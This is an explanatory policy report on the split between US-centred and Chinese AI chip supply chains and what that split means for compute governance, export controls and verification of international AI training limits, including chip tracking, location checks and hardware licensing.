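# How separate US and Chinese AI stacks affect compute governance and international AI safety agreements

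## What are the two AI stacks, and what is compute governance?

Compute governance means steering or limiting AI development by monitoring, allocating or restricting computing power, or compute. The idea took shape when American companies designed nearly all the advanced chips that AI runs on, so a government with influence over those companies had influence over AI development almost anywhere. China is now building its own version of the whole supply chain, and the US government has spent four years restricting what Chinese firms may buy from the American one. This separation makes it harder to rely on that influence and matters for any agreement between the two countries to limit AI, because many proposals for checking compliance start with the hardware.

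An AI stack is the set of layers that a country or company needs to build and run AI. Chip factories are at the bottom. The next layer is AI chips, or accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Programmers use the chips through the chip makers' software, data centres house them by the thousand, and cloud companies rent them out. The models are the top layer.

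| Layer | US-centred stack | Chinese stack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip factories | TSMC in Taiwan, with machines from the Dutch company ASML | SMIC and other factories in mainland China |
| AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | Huawei (Ascend), Cambricon, Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin, Hygon |
| Chip software | CUDA (Nvidia), ROCm (AMD) | CANN (Huawei) and the other makers' own software |
| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance, Huawei |
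| Models | Claude, GPT, Gemini | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi |

The first stack is called "US-centred" rather than American because its factories are mostly in Taiwan and its most advanced chipmaking machines come from the Netherlands. Software does much to keep the stacks separate. Engineers have been building on CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its chips, since 2007. CUDA code must be converted to run on a Huawei Ascend chip, so a laboratory that switches chips also has to rework its programs.

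### How the two governments drove the split

In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of any AI chip that matched or beat Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls set thresholds for a chip's processing power and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia could escape the ban by lowering only the link speed. It blew tiny fuses on finished A100s to slow their links and sold them as the A800. It followed with the H800, a cut-down version of the newer H100. Both were close enough to the originals that Chinese firms had little reason to smuggle and bought them legally until Washington tightened the thresholds in October 2023.

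The United States and its allies also tried to limit China's chip production. They restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China. American rules also barred Chinese firms from having advanced AI chips made at foreign factories such as TSMC's, and in December 2024 Washington added export controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor in an AI chip. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, blames these measures for SMIC's inability to get past 7-nanometre technology, the generation TSMC used to make the A100.

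Nvidia designed its next chip for China, the H20, to fit under the tighter limits. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the Trump administration halted sales in April 2025 and let them resume three months later. By then the obstacle was in China, where regulators questioned the chip's security and Beijing kept it out.

On December 8, 2025, the administration went further and announced that it would approve the H200, which has about six times the processing power of the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes the terms set by a rule of January 13, 2026. Officials would judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and the chips had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent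 tariff.

McGuire read Beijing's refusal of the H20 as almost certainly a bargaining move to get better chips. That theory looks weaker now that Beijing has also refused most of the better chips it was offered. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress of "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under individual Chinese import licences (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) attributes a simpler explanation to the Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise, that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better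 Nvidia hardware.

That preference had been visible for some time. In February 2025, according to CSIS, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading more than 2,000 companies in an effort to make the semiconductor supply chain over 70 percent self-sufficient by 2028. Tang and Tran cite reports that regulators approved some imports only if buyers also bought domestic chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30.

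The American opening then closed. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in its third quarter and has stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In the same week of November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), announced restrictions on the remote use of American chips through data centres in third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.)

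### Who supplies China's chips, and how to count them

Nvidia had about 95 percent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to its co-founder Jensen Huang, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). The research firm IDC puts China's data-centre AI chip shipments at 2.008 million for the first half of 2026, as reported in 劉 (2026), *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*. Nvidia supplied 34 percent of these, or about 678,000 chips, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier. Huawei supplied 28 percent, or about 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. Reuters reported IDC's figures for both companies. T-Head had 7 percent, Cambricon 5, Kunlunxin 4 and Hygon 3, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

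A second research firm, TrendForce, measures AI servers instead of chips and forecasts the whole year. It expects foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market to fall from 34 percent in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). The two firms' figures are not directly comparable, but they show the same trend.

Chip counts generally understate the American share of computing power because the best American chips are much more powerful. McGuire put them at about five times the power of Huawei's best in late 2025. Even if Huawei made two million AI chips in 2026, a deliberately generous assumption, McGuire estimated that it would produce about 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia does worldwide. IDC's half-year count suggests that Huawei is closer to McGuire's middle case of one million. The exact percentages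 deserve some caution, because McGuire wants to keep the export controls and the estimate rests on company roadmaps and guesses about factory output, but even large errors would not close the gap.

Analysts compare mixed stocks of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would give the same performance. Researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI laboratory, found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100. If every one of Huawei's 572,000 chips were a 910C, then, they would amount to

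572,000 × 0.6 ≈ 343,000 H100-equivalents.

Some of Huawei's chips were probably weaker models, so its true figure is likely lower. Nvidia's 678,000 chips are harder to convert because, as 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out, IDC did not specify which products it had counted, or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200 and B300. An H200 has roughly the processing power of an H100, and an H20 has about a sixth of it. If all the chips were H20s, they would equal about 113,000 H100s, a third of Huawei's figure. If they were all B200s, which Washington does not allow Nvidia to sell to China, they would equal several times Huawei's figure. Kessler's testimony makes it unlikely that many were licensed H200s. Unit counts understate the American share worldwide, but whether they did so in China in early 2026 depends on a product mix that IDC has not published.

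The amount of calculation has a unit of its own. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Chips have speeds in FLOP per second, and a training run has a size in total FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work, and an H800 computes at about the same speed, since Nvidia slowed mainly its links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 2,788,000 chip-hours on H800s, as CSIS notes, which gives

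2,788,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP.

That figure is for chips running at full speed throughout. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips, and at a third of full speed the run would use about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek-V3 also shows that a Chinese model can be trained on American chips. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that Chinese suppliers had passed half of the domestic market, while Nvidia still dominated the training of frontier models, those at or near the most capable level of their time. Technopolis News claims that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. It cites no analysis for this sweeping claim, but it quotes an export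 lawyer who thinks the work may have happened in data centres abroad. China has separated from the American stack faster in running models than in training the best ones, and IDC's figures fit that picture. Graphics processors (GPUs), the type most widely used for training, fell by 26 percent to 991,000 units in the first half of 2026, while other accelerators, which often run models after training, grew by nearly 80 percent and overtook GPUs for the first time.

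### Why regulators turned to compute

AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through compute, based on four properties of compute.

Compute is detectable because training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, usually in one large data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres of the size used to train GPT-4 (above roughly 100 megawatts) existed in 2023.

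Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip in use by one developer is not available to another, whereas anyone can copy a published dataset or algorithm at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable too. An inspector can count chips, and each chip has a measurable speed, memory and link bandwidth. Developers' talent matters as much to AI, but nobody has a comparable way to measure it.

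The remaining property is a concentrated supply chain. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, ASML was the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPU design. Concentration strengthens the other properties because a regulator dealing with a handful of companies can find out how many chips exist and where they went, and can stop the next shipment.

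Sastry and colleagues saw several uses for compute governance. Governments could see more of AI development, for example through an international register of AI chips or a requirement that cloud companies report large training runs. They could direct compute towards safer or more useful projects. They could also enforce rules, for instance with physical limits on how many chips a developer can link together. The same paper discusses the approach's weaknesses at length. Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires, some dangerous models are small, and running a copy of a finished model takes relatively little hardware. The paper also lists decoupling as a risk, because chip controls give the countries they target a reason to build their own chips.

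Separation weakens some of the four properties more than others. A data center full of Ascend chips is as easy to detect by its power use as one full of Nvidia chips, and probably easier for the same work, since Tang and Tran rate the H200 as more energy-efficient than Huawei's chips. Exclusion also still works, except that Washington can deny a developer American chips and only Beijing can deny it Chinese ones. Anyone with access can count the chips, but outsiders, who could once have started from Nvidia's sales records, have no such starting point for Huawei's chips.

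Separate stacks weaken supply-chain concentration most. When one supply chain served nearly every serious developer, an obligation on Nvidia or TSMC reached all of them, but it does not reach a laboratory that buys from Huawei. The Chinese supply chain is also concentrated. According to IDC, Huawei, T-Head, Kunlunxin and Cambricon hold 95 percent of China's market for non-GPU accelerators. These companies are few enough for a regulator to work with, but only a Chinese regulator could do so.

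Analysts disagree about how far the two stacks have separated. Tang and Tran warn that each new American condition on chips and cloud services may hasten the end of the dependence that makes such conditions effective. McGuire thinks China's dependence is growing because its need for compute is rising faster than its factories can supply it. The supply chains are also less separate near the bottom, where chips are made, than at the top. According to McGuire, TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the bare processors inside the finished chips, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and it is unclear how many of Huawei's 2025 chips used dies from that stock.

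## What would an international AI agreement have to check?

An agreement to limit AI training would need a limit that each country could verify the other was following, and most published proposals set that limit in FLOP. Some existing laws also use FLOP but rely on developers to report it truthfully. The European Union's AI Act, for example, puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to confirm what developers report. Governments can manage without one at home because they can demand a company's records and punish it for lying, but the US and Chinese governments don't have these powers over each other's developers, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek.

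Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that wherever enough chips exist to break an agreement, those chips must be in a "control regime", meaning monitoring that would catch and stop a violation. They divide the checking into keeping declared facilities within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared existing chips. The search for undeclared chips succeeds if those still hidden are too few in total to break the agreement, and that number depends on where the agreement sets its limit.

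### Where published proposals set the limit

The strictest limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the danger of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on existing models. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, each with a veto over the technical body that coordinates the checks.

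The draft would also require any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, to be in a declared facility. The threshold is based on speed and memory, whatever the brand, and Scher and colleagues name Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 Ascend chips, among the systems it would cover. At 60 percent of an H100 each, those chips come to about 230 H100-equivalents, 14 times the threshold. Countries would have 120 days to gather such clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of them. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and allows force as a last resort against a project to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for these measures does not exist today.

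A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ that DeepSeek used for V3. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* argues for a limit this low on the grounds that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take.

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) also argues for stopping short of superintelligence, but with a limit a thousand times higher. The essay's *Appendixes* give an example with a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP and compulsory registration above 10²⁵. Miotti and colleagues chose the same two figures in *A Narrow Path* (2025), according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. That comparison also lists a strict ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP for *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), but the paper mentions that number only as an example of the figures in regulatory proposals.

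A fixed limit on training compute becomes looser over time because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that this requirement falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a limit must fall tenfold about every two years to keep abilities constant, and the thousandfold gap between the highest and lowest proposed limits amounts to a little over six years of progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel keep lowering the limit, while the MIRI draft restricts research to slow algorithmic progress. The compute used in the largest training runs has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). The largest runs are therefore becoming easier to detect, even as a run that reaches any given level of ability becomes easier to hide.

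### From a limit to a number of chips

If an H100 averages 40 percent of its peak speed during training, it contributes about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 289,000 chip-days.

That is 10,000 chips for 29 days. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 1,000 chips for 29 days. Someone trying to escape notice could also use fewer chips for longer.

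| Training limit | Proposal | Chip-days | H100s needed to reach it in 30 days | H100s needed to reach it in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues | 28.9 million | 965,000 | 79,000 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues (example) | 289,000 | 9,600 | 790 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 28,900 | 960 | 79 |

Exceeding a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP within a year would take tens of thousands of chips, but exceeding 10²⁴ would take only 79, so inspectors enforcing the lower limit would have to look for much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 100 H100s and their cooling fit in a 12-metre container. Outsiders can probably find most sites with at least 10,000 chips, but their chances drop sharply below that size.

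MIRI accepts this drawback. Its researchers agree that a run on 100,000 chips is much more noticeable than one on 1,000, but they gave ease of monitoring little weight when they chose the limit. They also admit that countries probably could not reliably monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. The 16-chip threshold is meant to make cheating slow. On their faster assumptions (8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed), 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with about five years at the rate used above.

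The MIRI draft would use the same reasoning to decide the order in which countries register their chips. On those assumptions, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.2 days, so countries would register clusters above that size on the first day. Clusters of 1,000 would take 12 days and have a deadline of day 10. Clusters of 100 would take 117 days and have a deadline of day 100. The timetable allows two years for the smallest clusters, which is hard to reconcile with the 120 days in the treaty text.

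### Keeping declared facilities within the rules

For a declared facility, the evidence is a record of what its chips have been doing. In the method described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), the operator logs the work, inspectors confirm that the log is right, and the facility passes if the unexplained chip time is not enough for a forbidden run.

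The lower the training limit, the more complete a facility's records of chip use must be. A facility with 10,000 H100s has 3.65 million chip-days in a year. Its operator must account for 92 percent of them to rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than 99 percent to rule out one of 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the whole facility about eight years, so it could not break a limit that high on its own within a year. Inspectors would still have to combine the records of several sites, because separate data centres can share a training run. Scher and Thiergart worry about groups of sites with around 5,000 chips each.

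The operator holds the logs, and the host government decides whether to admit foreign inspectors. The chip maker matters if the check depends on something inside the chip, such as firmware that reports its activity, and much less if inspectors rely on cameras, power readings and rerunning some of the logged work. Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties can solve this task at almost any training limit, because inspectors who remain unsure can have the power cut. That holds only while the host government cooperates.

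### Bringing every new chip under monitoring

To track new chips, inspectors need matching counts from each stage of production: processor fabrication, high-bandwidth memory production, packaging, testing and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this feasible today because so few firms are involved. They list ASML, three memory makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) and TSMC, which also dominates packaging. They argue that the parties could halt production if tracking failed.

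None of the companies on that list is Chinese. Instructions to TSMC and ASML would not stop SMIC from making Ascend processors with the equipment it already has. Scher and colleagues acknowledge China's emerging supply chain but still consider it quite feasible to monitor existing production. Their draft would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track, but in China, Beijing would have to order the halt.

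Even small leaks of chips matter. If 1 percent of the 572,000 chips that Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 went missing, and all were Ascend 910Cs, they would equal about 3,400 H100s. That is enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in just over a week or 10²⁵ in 12 weeks, though 10²⁷ would take 23 years. The same share of Nvidia's far larger output would provide more computing power. Tracking can also fail when the two countries share a supplier, as TSMC's illicit production for Huawei showed.

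Aguirre's example plan relies heavily on the American supply chain. The US government would first ask companies to pause their largest training runs if they were based in the United States, did business there or used chips made there. It would then negotiate with China and other chip-making countries, each of which would bind its own manufacturers. The first step would not cover a Chinese laboratory that trains on Huawei chips and sells nothing in America.

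### Finding undeclared chips

The remaining task is to find undeclared chips already in use. Scher and Thiergart knew of no central record of the millions of existing AI chips. They would put more effort into tracing chips than into searching for secret data centres, because a hidden site is hard to tell from an ordinary one and chips can be followed through their sales.

Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers, including Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Lenovo. They reason that even a secret government project probably bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. This works best when the seller and the buyer are under different governments. If a Chinese state project bought Ascend chips from Huawei, Beijing would control both sets of records, and Washington would have the same advantage if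 a US government project bought from Nvidia.

American records are incomplete too. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, and Nvidia's sales records would list only the first buyer. Even 100,000 H100s in one place could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in three days. To fill the gaps, each side could examine electricity records, interview the technicians who build data centres and encourage whistleblowers. Most of these methods need help from the government under suspicion, but each side could also use satellites and spies without that help.

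Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if the parties track new chips properly, they need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips could reach those sites afterward. If one country's factories are outside any tracking that the other side trusts, the search has to continue for as long as the agreement lasts.

### What the three tasks depend on

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they do not model how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. They assume that the parties have carried out each solution successfully, and they leave aside legal and sovereignty disputes. This is a large omission for two countries with separate supply chains, since many of the measures Koopmanschap and Barten list rely on a government to inspect its own companies honestly. Scher and colleagues address the problem by proposing that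 each country run its own verification and intelligence work alongside the joint body, and they warn that the agreement could collapse without mutual confidence.

| Task | Evidence and who holds it | Reliance on a common chip supplier | Reliance on one government's legal reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep declared facilities within the rules | Activity logs, held by operators | Low for cameras, power readings and repeated work; high for checks inside the chip | High: the host government admits inspectors and can order a shutdown |
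| Bring every new chip under monitoring | Production counts, held by chip factories, memory makers and packagers | High: the case for feasibility rests on TSMC, ASML and three memory makers | High for Chinese-made chips: only Beijing can open or halt the factories |
| Find undeclared chips | Sales records, held by chip and server makers; electricity records, held by utilities; satellite images and informants' reports, held by intelligence agencies | High for sales records: Nvidia's say nothing about Huawei's chips | High for records, searches and interviews; low for satellites and spying |

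## Can location checks and built-in chip controls reach Chinese-made chips?

Sales records show who bought a chip first, but most smuggling happens after that sale. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes the usual method. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026.

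Controls built into a chip, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, could keep working even when there are no more records of where the chip went. Some Nvidia chips already run software that helps to show which country they are in, and other designs would stop a chip from working without permission. American researchers and lawmakers developed these ideas for American chips, mostly to enforce export controls.

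### How a delay limits where a chip can be

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip. Its signals rarely get inside data centres, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the cost of faking them at about $200. Locating a chip by nearby phone masts or Wi-Fi routers would probably mean adding an antenna to it, and those networks are insecure too. IAPS prefers to time how long a chip takes to answer a message, because no signal can beat its physical speed limit. The check has four steps:

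1. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, generates a random number, signs it with its cryptographic key, and sends it to the chip.
2. The chip checks that signature and signs the number with a private key of its own, which the manufacturer built into it.
3. The landmark records when the answer arrives and checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's records.
4. The landmark converts the delay into a maximum distance.

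The random number prevents anyone from preparing an answer in advance, and the chip's key prevents another machine near the landmark from answering in its place. A smuggler could use a computer near the landmark to relay messages to a distant chip, but the extra distance would lengthen the delay.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second. If d is the distance to the chip, v the speed of the signal, RTT the round-trip time and t the time the chip spends signing, then

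d ≤ v(RTT − t) / 2.

Each millisecond of travel time therefore allows at most 100 km of distance. Suppose that a company claims to keep a chip in Singapore, and a landmark there gets an answer in under 26 milliseconds. Even if the chip took no time to sign, so that t = 0, its distance is less than

200,000 km/s × 0.026 s ÷ 2 = 2,600 km.

The chip is not in Hong Kong, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore, but it could still be on the Chinese island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away. A reply in under 20 milliseconds would rule out Hainan. An honest owner with a chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away, would pass easily. The reply would need at least 3 milliseconds, which leaves plenty of time for delays from winding cables and slow routers.

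The formula gives only an upper limit on distance. A slow answer may come from a distant chip or from a nearby one on a congested network, so it is a reason to investigate but not proof by itself. IAPS therefore treats detecting smuggling as an easier problem than locating a chip anywhere on Earth. The owner of a chip in Malaysia wants to prove that it is not in China, and so has every reason to answer quickly. To locate a chip with no claimed location, a regulator must combine delays from several landmarks, and a dishonest owner can distort the result by slowing some of the answers.

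The check also depends on the regulator's assumptions. If the regulator allows 3 milliseconds for signing and the chip needs only 1, the chip can be 200 km farther away than it appears. Assuming that signing takes no time (t = 0) avoids that problem. IAPS also warns about dark fibre, which is private cable without the usual congestion and detours. If the regulator has estimated distances from ordinary internet traffic, a smuggler can use dark fibre to make a chip look closer than it is, although the signals still cannot travel faster than the formula assumes. Signals over a radio link or hollow-core fibre can, because they travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. To allow for those, the regulator would need an answer from Singapore within about 17 milliseconds to rule out Hong Kong. A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key could also leave a copy next to the landmark and take the chip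 anywhere.

### What location checks would cost, and what they would find

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks. IAPS estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. For full coverage, Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million annually. Both estimates are small compared with the billions of dollars' worth of chips that smugglers have moved.

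*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It compares methods of tracking chips on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and favors a central system of pings (the timed messages described above), with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Pings become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET concludes that the US government could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that these would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive. It also finds significant shortcomings, which it thinks the debate has neglected.

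One difficulty is that a smuggled chip can stop responding to location checks. Inspectors would find this suspicious only if they expected a response, and legally held chips also stop responding when they break or their owners switch them off. If that happened to 2 percent of a million exported chips, inspectors would have 20,000 false leads. CSET therefore recommends that one body keep track of where every chip should be, even after resale. It also recommends that a certified third party run the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that companies be allowed to try different methods before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency that enforces US export controls, imposes one.

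The checks are also imprecise. CSET puts their best accuracy at about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's local customers or be part of a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass the same location check in either case. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* accordingly pairs location checks with checks on who is using the chips and for what, and chooses methods that could be ready in about a year.

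### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal to make location checks compulsory is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the act covers categories 3A090 and 4A090 of the US export control list, which include high-performance AI chips and the computers that contain them. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted or tampered with their products.

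The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central clause, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered products sent abroad, up from 180 days in the 2025 version. As far as practicable, the mechanism must allow reliable checks on whether anyone has illegally diverted the product.

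The bill's "chip security mechanism" need not be inside the chip. Any one of the listed methods would be enough, including periodic audits at the customer's site or timed pings. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) includes statements from the companies themselves among the options. The Commerce Department would choose, so the same law could produce a worldwide network of landmark servers or just a collection of signed statements. Rehman, who has no legal training, sensibly objects that the bill does not require audits to be unannounced, so an operator could move incriminating chips before the auditors arrived.

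The Act does not require kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, though opponents often raise them. In 2025, after Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips, Nvidia published a statement that they contained neither kill switches nor backdoors. Transformer points out that timed location checks need neither. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Act, says the software would not reveal which models a chip was training or what data it was processing.

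Congress has not yet passed the Act, but it is close. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Of the other two bills, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would tighten restrictions on chipmaking machines. Beijing denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

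### Whether the technology works

The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the Act in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In November Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the Act, told MIT Technology Review that he recalled Nvidia representatives privately saying of the measures, "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

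Foster is a former particle physicist who has designed computer chips, so he is unlikely to have misunderstood the engineering, but he is also campaigning for the bill. Nvidia's public actions since then are better evidence. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool for verifying the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Introduced in 2025, the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It estimates location from server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

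After that announcement it is hard to argue that location checks are infeasible, but the industry can still doubt that they would stop determined smugglers. Customers run the Fleet Intelligence software themselves, and Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement. The requirement also covers only one type of customer. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asian ports. A shell company that resells chips without switching them on has no cloud service to monitor.

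### Designs that would stop a chip from working

Stronger designs would let a chip run only with permission. The simplest is region locking, which IAPS compares to printer cartridges that work only in certain countries. A chip that could not verify its location would shut down, or would run with slower links to other chips until its owner explained the problem. A smuggler could then no longer keep using a chip by preventing it from responding to location checks.

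Offline licensing does not need an internet connection. The chip contains a counter and the public key of a licensing authority. The authority issues a signed file that names one chip and a permitted amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, counts its operations and stops when it reaches the limit, and its owner has to obtain another file to continue. At the 40 percent of peak speed assumed earlier for an H100, a licence for 10²¹ FLOP would last

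10²¹ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days.

An authority that had issued 10,000 such licences would know that they could support at most one training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A smuggled chip would stop working within a month, wherever it was. The weak points are the counter and the stored key, since an owner who could reset the counter or replace the key could use the chip without limit. The licensing authority would also have great power over every customer, because it could disable their chips by refusing new licences, though more slowly than with a kill switch.

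Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would go further by putting a second, secure processor next to the AI chip, inside a casing that reveals or resists tampering. This processor would monitor the data entering and leaving the AI chip and enforce rules, such as a maximum cluster size or a limit on the length of a training run. It could also give outsiders a signed statement that the chip had followed the rules, without revealing what the chip had computed. "Flexible" means that the rules could change after the chip is sold. The designers have suggested requiring signatures from several parties for each change, so that no single government could rewrite the rules for everyone.

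| Mechanism | What happens to a smuggled chip | Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Timed location check | It fails the check or stops answering, but keeps working | Researchers have demonstrated it on the H100; Nvidia uses communication delays in Fleet Intelligence |
| Region locking | It shuts down or slows when it cannot verify its location | Proposal |
| Offline licensing | It stops when its licence runs out | Proposal; a bill from Foster may require a version of it |
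| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | It refuses work that breaks the rules | Research design that needs new hardware |

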